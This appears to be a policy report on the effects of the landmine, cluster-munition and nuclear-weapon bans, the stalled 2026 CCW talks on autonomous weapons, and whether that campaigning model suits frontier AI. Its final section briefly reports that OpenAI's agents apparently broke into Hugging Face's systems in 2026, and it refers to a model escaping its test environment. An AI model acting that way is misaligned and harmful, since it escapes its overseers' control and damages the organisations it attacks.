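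American forces may have used mines again in March 2026. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the latest Landmine Monitor, which cites geolocated images suggesting that the United States dropped antivehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran. The treaty does not cover antivehicle mines, but the system involved, GATOR, can scatter antipersonnel mines along with them.

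The conduct of other states outside the treaty gives Bower's argument less support. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the Monitor began publishing in 1999, and Russia has laid them across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), a summary of the 2026 Monitor, also names Iran and North Korea. Campaigners can fairly call that a short list, but a simple count of users does not adjust for whether states had reason to use mines, and most states outside the treaty were probably not fighting wars in which they would have wanted them.

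Production figures need similar care. More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines. The Monitor listed 12 producers in 2025 and 15 in 2026, with Poland among the additions. But it counts any non-party that has not ruled out production as a producer, and only five of the 15 (India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea) appear to be making or developing mines now.

Stockpile destruction is the treaty's most tangible result. Ninety-four parties have destroyed more than 55 million of their own mines, but this is not evidence that the treaty restrained outsiders. Earlier editions of the Monitor estimated that outsiders' stocks had also fallen, from about 160 million mines in 1999 to fewer than 50 million, though much of that fall came from a lower estimate for China. Stocks may also have fallen because old mines expire and because the CCW's amended protocol, which China and Russia accepted,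 outlawed some older types.

Casualty totals get the most press attention but are the least suited to showing whether the bans restrained states that stayed outside. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured 7,093 people in 2020 and about 4,700 in 2022, according to The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026). The total rose to 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025. A person injured in 2025 may have stepped on a mine laid decades earlier. Syria's casualties rose by more than half as people returned to contaminated land, The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports. Some 39 of the 54 countries and areas with casualties belong to the treaty.

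Casualty figures by type of mine are a little more helpful. Improvised mines, many of them made by armed groups, caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other type. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011. The figure for factory-made mines comes closer to measuring what governments do, though it also includes casualties from old mines.

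### Cluster munitions: restraint among members only

Members of the cluster munitions convention have kept to it. The Monitor has confirmed no use by any member since 2008, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026), although someone used the weapons in northern Mali, which is a member, in May 2026. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the same annual Monitor report, reports that 42 members have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions.

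Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all outside the convention, used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Eighteen non-parties make the weapons or reserve the right to, and the Monitor found evidence of new production in nine of them, including China, India, Russia and South Korea.

The casualty figures are more informative here, because the Monitor counts casualties from attacks separately from those caused by leftover submunitions. Attacks caused 946 of the 1,063 casualties it recorded in 2025, and all 946 were in Myanmar and Ukraine, neither of which is a party. The total was nearly 240% higher than the year before, according to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026). Some of that increase may come from better reporting, since about 40 attacks in 2024 had no published casualty numbers, according to Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over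 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions*.

American policy moved towards the convention for a time. Within weeks of the Dublin conference in 2008, the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would not use cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. It dropped the deadline in November 2017. In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, which was running short of artillery shells. He called it a difficult decision, and the United Kingdom, Canada and Spain publicly distanced themselves from it. The stigma was strong enough to make Biden explain himself, but it did not stop the shipments, and at least seven transfers had taken place by October 2024.

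The United States has since shown less reluctance. In December 2025 it voted for the first time against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the convention. Only Russia also voted against it, while 138 states, including 25 non-parties, voted in favour. The United States also has a three-year contract to buy new cluster munitions from Israel, which had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan for private companies to move almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine. Some of the companies are Bulgarian, and Bulgaria, as a party to the convention, will have to decide whether to enforce the ban on assistance against them.

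### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster convention, citing national security. Twelve days later the defence ministers of Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland recommended that their countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty. They said in a joint statement that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". On 1 April Finland's prime minister announced that Finland would leave the treaty too. He said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes in its security environment.

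The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania from the Mine Ban Treaty took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, had warned of a "domino effect" in a press release from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), saying that Lithuania's earlier exit from the Convention on Cluster Munitions had already affected the landmine treaty. It may have, but fear of Russia would explain Lithuania's decisions to leave both treaties.

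Several of these countries' armed forces had recently seen no need to leave. In January 2024, Latvia's army advised against withdrawing, and its commander said other weapons worked better and mines did little against mechanised infantry. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was currently no need to withdraw. Finland's defence forces wrote in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability.

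Gabelnick thinks the governments want to show voters that they are doing something about the threat. That may be part of the reason, but the plans are too large to be only symbolic. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and its officials have raised the possibility of exporting some to allies. Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028.

Ukraine stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty but broke it. On 18 July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty during its war with Russia, although the treaty does not allow suspension. It has since made and used antipersonnel mines, including some dropped by drones. Bower could point out that Ukraine looked for a legal basis instead of ignoring the rule, but the rule did not stop it from laying mines.

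If the stigma were strong, states that left the treaty should have faced serious consequences. At least 22 parties expressed concern, as did the African Group and the UN Secretary-General, but ICBL-CMC calls the public response of other members "relatively muted". It is hard to identify any penalty for the five governments that left. The International Human Rights Clinic advises campaigners to present setbacks as the acts of particular states, not as the collapse of a norm, which is a fair description so far. All five states border Russia, and no others have left. Lebanon joined the treaty during a conflict, bringing the membership to 162.

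### Banks and pension funds

Campaigners have also asked investors not to own or lend to companies that make these weapons. Several parties to the cluster convention, including Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland, restrict such investments by law. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, began excluding makers of cluster munitions in 2005, before the Oslo process started.

Excluding a company from a fund may have little effect on it, since someone else can buy the shares. The Norwegian fund excluded Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, in January 2009, but Textron kept making them until 2016. When it stopped, it cited falling orders and the difficulty of getting official approval for foreign sales. The US government had just held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia after reports of civilian casualties in Yemen. Stigma probably helped end American production,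 but it seems to have worked more through export decisions than through shareholders.

The Israeli company Elbit Systems is a better example for supporters of divestment. After it bought the cluster munition maker IMI in 2018, HSBC sold its Elbit shares and Elbit said it would not continue IMI's work on the weapons. Elbit is a listed company with customers in many countries, so it could lose investors and customers. The American contract of 2025 went to Tomer, which the Israeli state owns, so banks have no shares in it to sell.

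Investors have had even less effect on nuclear weapons. Norway's fund excluded Boeing, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman over nuclear weapons work in 2006, more than a decade before the TPNW. Northrop Grumman is now building the next intercontinental missile for the United States government, which does not need the fund's approval to buy it.

### Nuclear weapons: fewer warheads, but not because of the ban

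The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states had 14,935 warheads in January 2017, six months before the TPNW was adopted. Its estimate for January 2025 was 12,241, a figure that Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) repeats. The United States and Russia account for all of the fall, mostly because they dismantled warheads they had already retired. They have done this since the end of the Cold War, so the treaty should not be credited with the fall. Over the same eight years, SIPRI's estimate for China rose from 270 to 600.

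Other limits on nuclear weapons have meanwhile weakened. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, leaving those forces without binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). In May a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement for the third time in a row.

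The TPNW has kept growing. It had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, and 46 more states observed. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The parties agreed on a UN-managed programme to match people harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund. They also called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control as AI enters command systems. According to ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026), they promised to stigmatise the possession of nuclear weapons by any state and to challenge the "fallacy" of deterrence.

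The conference president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, said that the treaty's norms were already affecting the nuclear-armed states. Melissa Parke, the head of ICAN, offered two examples. The United Kingdom had opened an inquiry concerning veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France had widened its compensation law during the conference. She suggested that both governments knew the issue mattered to the parties. The timing could be a coincidence, and in any case both measures deal with past tests. Neither reduces the number of British or French warheads or their role in defence policy.

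### Would they have held back anyway?

A simpler explanation than stigma is that armies gave up weapons they did not much want. The Latvian, Estonian and Finnish assessments support this explanation, at least for mines, and so does the American exception for Korea. After 1991 American forces mostly fought short offensives or long campaigns against insurgents, in which their own minefields could easily have hindered them.

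Opponents of the ban say that mines are valuable. The Heritage Foundation (2022) quotes General Martin Dempsey, who called them "an important tool" in 2014, when he was the highest-ranking American officer. It also cites studies by the National Research Council and NATO that found they provide crucial tactical capabilities. This supports Bower's argument, because if mines are that useful, thirty years of American restraint is harder to explain without some political cost. Their usefulness also depends on the war, and they are much more useful along a front of hundreds of kilometres, with infantry attacking on foot, than they were in Baghdad.

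Members and outsiders are difficult to compare because states chose whether to join. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance with a treaty may only mean that the treaty requires little that governments would not have done anyway. The states most likely to need mines stayed out, so members would probably have used fewer than outsiders even without a treaty. But some members did give up a real capability. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined in 2012, and it now plans to make roughly that many again.

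Domestic politics explains much of the American pattern. Clinton, Obama and Biden tightened the rules on landmines, while Bush and Trump loosened them. The mine ban treaty's text stayed the same, so it cannot explain these changes, although it gave Democratic presidents a standard to move towards. Party doesn't explain everything, since Biden sent both anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions to Ukraine.

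### When outside pressure works

Pressure from a treaty seems to work on an outsider when it can comply without giving up much and depends on states that have joined. The United States met both conditions on mines. It had other weapons, and nearly all its NATO allies had joined the ban, which barred them from helping it lay mines. Russia and Myanmar had no comparable allies to offend and were fighting wars in which they wanted mines. Even close alliances have not helped with nuclear weapons, because most American allies have also stayed out of the TPNW.

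Fear can quickly undo this kind of restraint, especially when a state has kept its weapons. Finland left the treaty in January 2026 but does not expect to begin making mines until 2028, because it had destroyed its stock. The United States had changed its policy but kept about three million mines in storage, so when the Biden administration decided to send some to Ukraine, it could draw on that stock.

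## Why is there no treaty on autonomous weapons?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and most of them say they want new rules. They still have no treaty, largely because they hold the talks in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any one of 128 member states can block a decision. In November 2026 the members agreed to spend two more years on an "instrument" without settling whether it will be legally binding. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions did. Russia could not veto the treaty there, but several other countries that develop these weapons, including American allies, do not want binding rules either.

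### What a treaty would cover

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that once someone switches the weapon on, it responds to what its sensors pick up, so the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A remotely piloted drone does not count if a person still chooses the targets. An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles.

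The provisional definition in the *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This leaves out software that proposes targets for a person to approve, even if the person takes only seconds. Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays Guardian reporting. A treaty built on the group's definition would probably not apply to those strikes if a person approved each target.

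Most supporters want a two-tier treaty, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects are unpredictable and weapons that target people. Armies could keep other systems, such as those that shoot down missiles. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended limiting these systems' targets, the area they cover and how long they operate, and ensuring that a person can intervene. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that NGOs launched in 2013, has a similar plan, which would ban weapons that target people and any that humans cannot meaningfully control.

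Governments that agree to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest can still disagree about which to ban. A narrow ban would cover only weapons that no army could use lawfully. It would mostly restate existing law, which already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. A ban on targeting people would go much further, because it would forbid the use of autonomous weapons, however accurate, against enemy soldiers whom human soldiers may lawfully shoot.

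Some governments say existing law is enough. The United States argued in 2021 that a non-binding text would help clarify what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The weapons' military value is another reason. Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can find its own target keeps working when the link fails.

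Supporters reply that machines are bad at reading context. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR the risk of misidentifying a target is "incredibly high". Better technology might reduce that risk, but it would not answer the objection of UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who thinks letting such weapons kill would cross "a moral red line" even if they rarely made mistakes.

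### Twelve years of expert talks

CCW members held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since 2017, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed a list of principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, Russia, the United States and others resisted binding rules, and the members sent the subject back to the experts. A representative of Stop Killer Robots called the conference a dead end and said that willing states should continue elsewhere.

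In November 2023, CCW members gave the group a more concrete task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reproduced in UNODA, 2025). This wording let governments work on the contents without first agreeing to write a treaty. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept a draft, called the rolling text, and revised it as the talks went on. Agreement on any paragraph was provisional until the group agreed on all of them.

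In September 2025, 42 states jointly stated that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair later told a preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Russia and the United States had therefore both accepted a set of elements for an instrument, but had not agreed to a treaty.

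They had also weakened it. RBC-Ukraine reports that their delegations spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified military targets before a strike. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the meeting, who told the Washington Post that it was "death by a thousand paper cuts". Magnus Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he writes as an advocate, but he follows the drafting more closely than the news agencies do.

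### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution supporting the talks every year since 2023. The table shows the votes in the Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament before the full Assembly votes.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
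| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Support for the resolutions has not fallen as their requests have become more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in 2024 it arranged consultations in New York. On 29 October 2026 the committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but has opposed the two most recent ones.

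A vote for negotiations on "an instrument" is not the same as a vote for a treaty, because an instrument can be non-binding. Counts of the states that want binding rules are lower than 163 and vary by source. Løvold gives 130, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) says nearly 100.

China abstained in 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes its position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. The Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3, counts China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. The restrictions Beijing would accept depend on how autonomous weapons are defined. In a 2018 position paper, it described them as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to switch off once started, indiscriminate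 and able to evolve by themselves. A ban on weapons with all five characteristics would cover very few that an army wants to build.

### What each side wanted in Geneva

The CCW's seventh review conference, planned for 16–20 November 2026, had to decide what would follow the expert group's report. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a binding sixth protocol to the CCW, with a draft due that year. They left the choice of specific prohibitions to the negotiators.

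Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was about to chair the relevant committee, circulated a slower plan on 23 October. It called for 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots preferred one year. The United States proposed a five-year process to write non-binding guidelines, and Russia wanted discussions to continue without negotiations.

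### The conference, 16–21 November 2026

Russia began by blocking the agenda. It objected to letting observers, above all the European Union, speak during the debates. The EU had often used its time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the same dispute had stopped two smaller CCW meetings the week before. At those meetings, Russia said observers could speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and it wanted a guarantee that their session would stop if any state complained. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers said. The United States and the United Kingdom also objected to Russia's terms.

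The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, got around the problem by moving most of the talks into informal, closed meetings. This kept the conference going but shut out the observers. Antena 3 reports that it also shut out several states that do not belong to the CCW, and that Egypt's delegation shouted at Thöni in protest on the last day.

Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the proposal's wording changed over the final two days of the talks. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the important parts of the proposal were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly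 codify existing law. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that AFP saw a draft with the same idea.

The talks ran past their Friday deadline. During the night, supporters of a treaty first gave up "protocol" for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a "presumption of a protocol", then dropped the presumption. At about 2 a.m. the draft proposed that states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. the draft contained neither.

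The conference announced its decision at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. States will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the expert group will report back in 2028. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*). Under a consensus rule, this fear weakens a state's bargaining position. Russia could accept a conference that produced nothing, so the supporters had to make the concessions.

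### Who blocked what

Negotiators met in private for most of the week, and the final decision does not show who rejected which words. Press accounts mostly agree that Russia led the resistance, but they disagree about how much the United States contributed. Løvold blames both governments in his headline. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for consensus. One diplomat told AFP that "only one delegation" actively opposed a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent", suggesting that other countries were behind Russia.

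The United States voted against the October resolution and asked for five years of work on voluntary guidelines. It may well have negotiated more constructively than Russia in Geneva, but it did not want a binding treaty. Israel also voted against the resolution, and two EU diplomats told Politico that Israel, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey resisted binding rules at the conference.

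Reports conflict on what France and Germany wanted. According to IBTimes UK, NPR included them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. The Guardian listed them among the opponents of a binding law. Politico, which gives the most detail, reports that France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. If that is right, both wanted the talks to produce some kind of agreement but were not committed to a treaty.

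### What the new mandate allows

The new mandate requires the experts to produce an instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate asked only for elements of one. They can also recommend its legal status, including that of a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity.

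The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the fight over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal to set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the finished treaty in 2024. But that committee was told from the start to write a convention. The CCW's experts have no such instruction, so losing the word "protocol" was the larger concession. Any state can still refuse to make the instrument binding in 2028, even if the others have spent two years softening its contents to win that state's agreement.

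### Why campaigners stayed so long

When the CCW failed on landmines and later on cluster munitions, Canada and then Norway opened talks elsewhere within five months. Stop Killer Robots called the CCW a dead end in 2021, but in 2026 it was still asking the CCW for a one-year negotiating mandate, along with Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

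Human Rights Watch published its case for moving treaty negotiations out of the CCW in 2022. But NGOs cannot convene a treaty conference alone, and no government took the role that Canada and Norway had played. Austria hosted an international conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in 2024, but it did not lead to treaty negotiations. In October 2026 Norway was still asking for a strong mandate within the CCW.

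Governments had reasons to wait. The CCW talks never failed as clearly as those on cluster munitions had, because each round produced something, such as the 2019 principles, the 2023 mandate or the 2026 report. Leaving would have meant giving up on a process that was still making progress and that included the countries developing the weapons. The General Assembly also kept directing states back to the CCW in its resolutions.

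The evidence of harm was also weaker than it had been for landmines, because autonomous weapons were mostly a future problem in 2014. The facts are still disputed. Stop Killer Robots says armies have already tested or deployed such weapons, including in Ukraine, but experts told the news agency DPA that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. The dispute is hard to settle because the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a pilot was guiding it when it struck.

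The war in Ukraine made European governments more interested in autonomous weapons. Germany was in the core group that led the 1997 landmine talks, but in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons it reportedly would not insist on a binding protocol.

### Leaving the CCW

In their 2022 report, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic preferred to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, either through a free-standing process, as with landmines and cluster munitions, or under the General Assembly, as with the nuclear ban. In either case, no single state could remove the words "negotiate" or "protocol" from the text.

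A free-standing process would probably be faster and more ambitious. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in Geneva that states can agree treaties in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine. The Oslo process took that long. Participants could commit at the start to a ban on weapons that target people. The group of seven would be an obvious core, since all of them except Panama have helped lead talks on landmines, cluster munitions or nuclear weapons. They would still need a government willing to pay for conferences and annoy the United States.

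Negotiations in the General Assembly would include all 193 UN members, among them states such as Egypt that are outside the CCW, and would have a secretariat. But opponents could attend and argue for weaker terms, and NGOs might have less access, as in the nuclear talks. The 163 votes in October are also a poor guide to support for moving negotiations there, because those states voted for negotiations inside the CCW. Some may have done so because they knew the consensus rule would let them block a result they disliked.

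Main military users such as Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out under either route. The larger problem is that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey, which reportedly resisted binding rules in Geneva, might stay out too. Without those US allies, a treaty on autonomous weapons would put much less pressure on Washington than the landmine ban did. Stigma would also have to be effective against weapons that armies badly want, and it rarely has been.

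Compliance would be hard to check even among members. A drone that needs a pilot today may be able to choose its own targets after a software update, and an inspector could not see the difference from the outside.

A treaty might still do some good without the leading military powers. Its members would give up weapons that many of them could soon afford, and it could stop their companies from exporting such weapons. The UN human rights office has warned that without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could become more accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations. Export rules would help prevent this, though less so if Turkey and Israel, both major drone exporters, did not join.

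Supporters could also wait for the CCW to finish a text and then take it elsewhere. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did something similar in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus. Within a week, the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. However, that text was already strong enough for its supporters, and a CCW text might not be after Russia and the United States have spent two more years amending it.

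Calls to leave have grown louder. Just before the conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Afterwards, Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules elsewhere. No government appears to have convened such a process since the conference ended on 21 November.

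## Does the humanitarian method fit frontier AI?

The method behind the weapons bans is poorly suited to banning frontier AI, but it may work better for a narrower duty, such as requiring developers to keep a dangerous model off the internet while they test it. The landmine campaign asked armies to give up a cheap device that maimed civilians and that most armies could do without. Frontier models are general-purpose products that hospitals, programmers and governments want to use, and almost all the companies building them are in two countries that are unlikely to join a ban.

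### Six conditions

Campaigners had an easier task when a weapon was simple to define, had visible victims, had substitutes and could be given up without much loss. It also helped if the states that joined owned the weapon, and if investigators could trace the harm to its source. Landmines met these conditions reasonably well, but frontier AI does not fully meet any of them.

| Condition | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
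|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definable object | Yes | Yes, with exemptions | Yes | Partly: autonomy is a function | No: the frontier moves |
| Visible victims | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly decades ago | Few, and disputed | Some, but few physical injuries |
| Low cost of giving it up | Yes, for most armies in peacetime | Yes, for many armies | Not for states that own them | No | Not for developers or many users |
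| Available substitutes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Partly: piloted drones, unless jammed | Partly: older or narrower models |
| Conduct that parties control | Yes | Yes | Very little | Some | Use and sale, but little development |
| Attributable harm | Usually | Usually | Yes | Difficult | Sometimes |

Unlike a landmine, a frontier model can leave its category just because a competitor releases a better one. A treaty could instead set a fixed threshold, such as the computing power used in training, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Campaigners who called for a moratorium in September 2026 defined frontier AI by its "potential to cause severe or widespread harm", according to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). That definition covers the models people worry about, but someone has to test a model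 to judge its potential for harm, and the developer can dispute the result.

The same campaigners point to victims of fraud, surveillance and lost entry-level jobs. These harms are real, but many of them can also come from cheaper models, which would stay on sale under a ban on frontier models. The catastrophes that some scientists fear have not happened. The best-documented frontier incidents are the break-ins of 2026, but their direct victims were organisations such as Hugging Face, so they will not move the public as pictures of amputees did.

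Giving up AI would also deprive the people a ban is meant to protect of its benefits. Farmers in Cambodia gained nothing from the mines in their fields, but people harmed by AI can also benefit from it. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, endorsed the leaders' Call for Control while saying that his country wants to harness AI. The leading developer states also have a strategic reason not to give it up. Fortune (2026) describes a long-held belief that a pause would hand China an advantage, which makes it hard for Washington to stop first.

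Older or more specialised models are reasonable substitutes for frontier models in many office tasks, but poor ones when the purpose is to stay ahead of someone else, such as when defending a network against an attacker who has the newest model.

Frontier AI differs from landmines most in what the parties to a ban control. States that joined the mine ban destroyed their own mines. Non-developer states that banned frontier training would promise not to do something their companies cannot yet do, much as the members of the nuclear ban had no warheads to dismantle. Non-developer states do control what their public agencies buy, what companies sell to their citizens and what happens in data centres on their territory.

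Attributing an attack by AI agents depends partly on the developer. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then said so publicly, which a criminal group running a downloaded model would not do.

### The case for borrowing from the weapons bans

The main arguments for borrowing from these campaigns concern AI in weapons, so they don't automatically apply to chatbots and coding agents. In *From Landmines to Algorithms*, a paper in a series from Thailand's foreign ministry, Kamnerdrat (2026) admits that mines and AI are technically very different but finds the politics "remarkably similar". NGOs helped middle powers get around the great powers. They also broke governments' monopoly on military data about mines by publishing their own assessments of how useful mines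 were, along with field data from Cambodia showing that most casualties were civilians.

This part of the method could carry over to frontier AI. Companies know far more about their models than any outsider does, as defence ministries once did about mines. Independent testers could narrow that gap by publishing their results, as field surgeons did for mines.

*Regulating new tools of warfare*, a 2021 study by the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, finds that weaker agreements came before all six of the treaties it features. For instance, the CCW's 1980 protocol on mines prepared the way for the later treaty that banned them. Supporters of today's non-binding AI declarations can hope that these will also lead to treaties. However, the study looks only at efforts that ended in a treaty, so it cannot show how often weak agreements fail to produce one.

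The study also calls the new technologies "omni-use" because armies, companies and ordinary people all use them. It therefore recommends restricting particular behaviour and uses of weapons, which would avoid defining a whole technology as a weapon.

Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit humanitarian worker writing on the ICRC's blog, draws on an older precedent, the ban on poison. In his account, states banned poison because its user cannot predict or limit whom it will kill. He applies this reasoning to autonomous weapons and says explicitly that AI itself is not the enemy. But the reasoning may suit frontier AI better than the argument against landmines does, because a model that breaks out of its test environment and into another company's computers is also beyond its user's control.

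His other precedent is blinding laser weapons, which CCW members banned in 1995 before armies had begun to use them widely. It shows that states can ban a weapon without waiting for thousands of victims. But the case was unusually easy. People can readily imagine going blind, and the ICRC had spent years persuading governments through meetings of medical and military experts. The United States and the United Kingdom also secured a narrow ban that covered only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. Separating the useful part of a frontier model from the dangerous part is much harder, because a model that can find a security flaw in order to fix it can also find one to exploit.

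### Why the landmine strategy suited autonomous weapons poorly

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against landmines and blinding lasers, and concluded that the newer campaign had copied the earlier ones too closely. Some of their reasons apply more strongly to general-purpose models and others less.

Their main objection is that autonomy is a function engineers can add to almost any system, in varying degrees, rather than a category of weapon. It also may not be visible from the outside. This makes it hard to draw the clear line between good and bad that stigma depends on. The problem is worse for a general-purpose model, which is not specifically a weapon and may be used both to write a school timetable and to attack a server.

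The legal argument is also harder to make. Landmine campaigners based their demand on the rule that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians. Rosert and Sauer point out that autonomous weapons do not necessarily break that rule, and the principle they do violate, meaningful human control, is not yet binding law. People mostly use frontier models in peacetime, when the laws of war do not apply. The moratorium campaigners sensibly compare AI with medicines and aircraft instead, but governments license those products rather than ban them.

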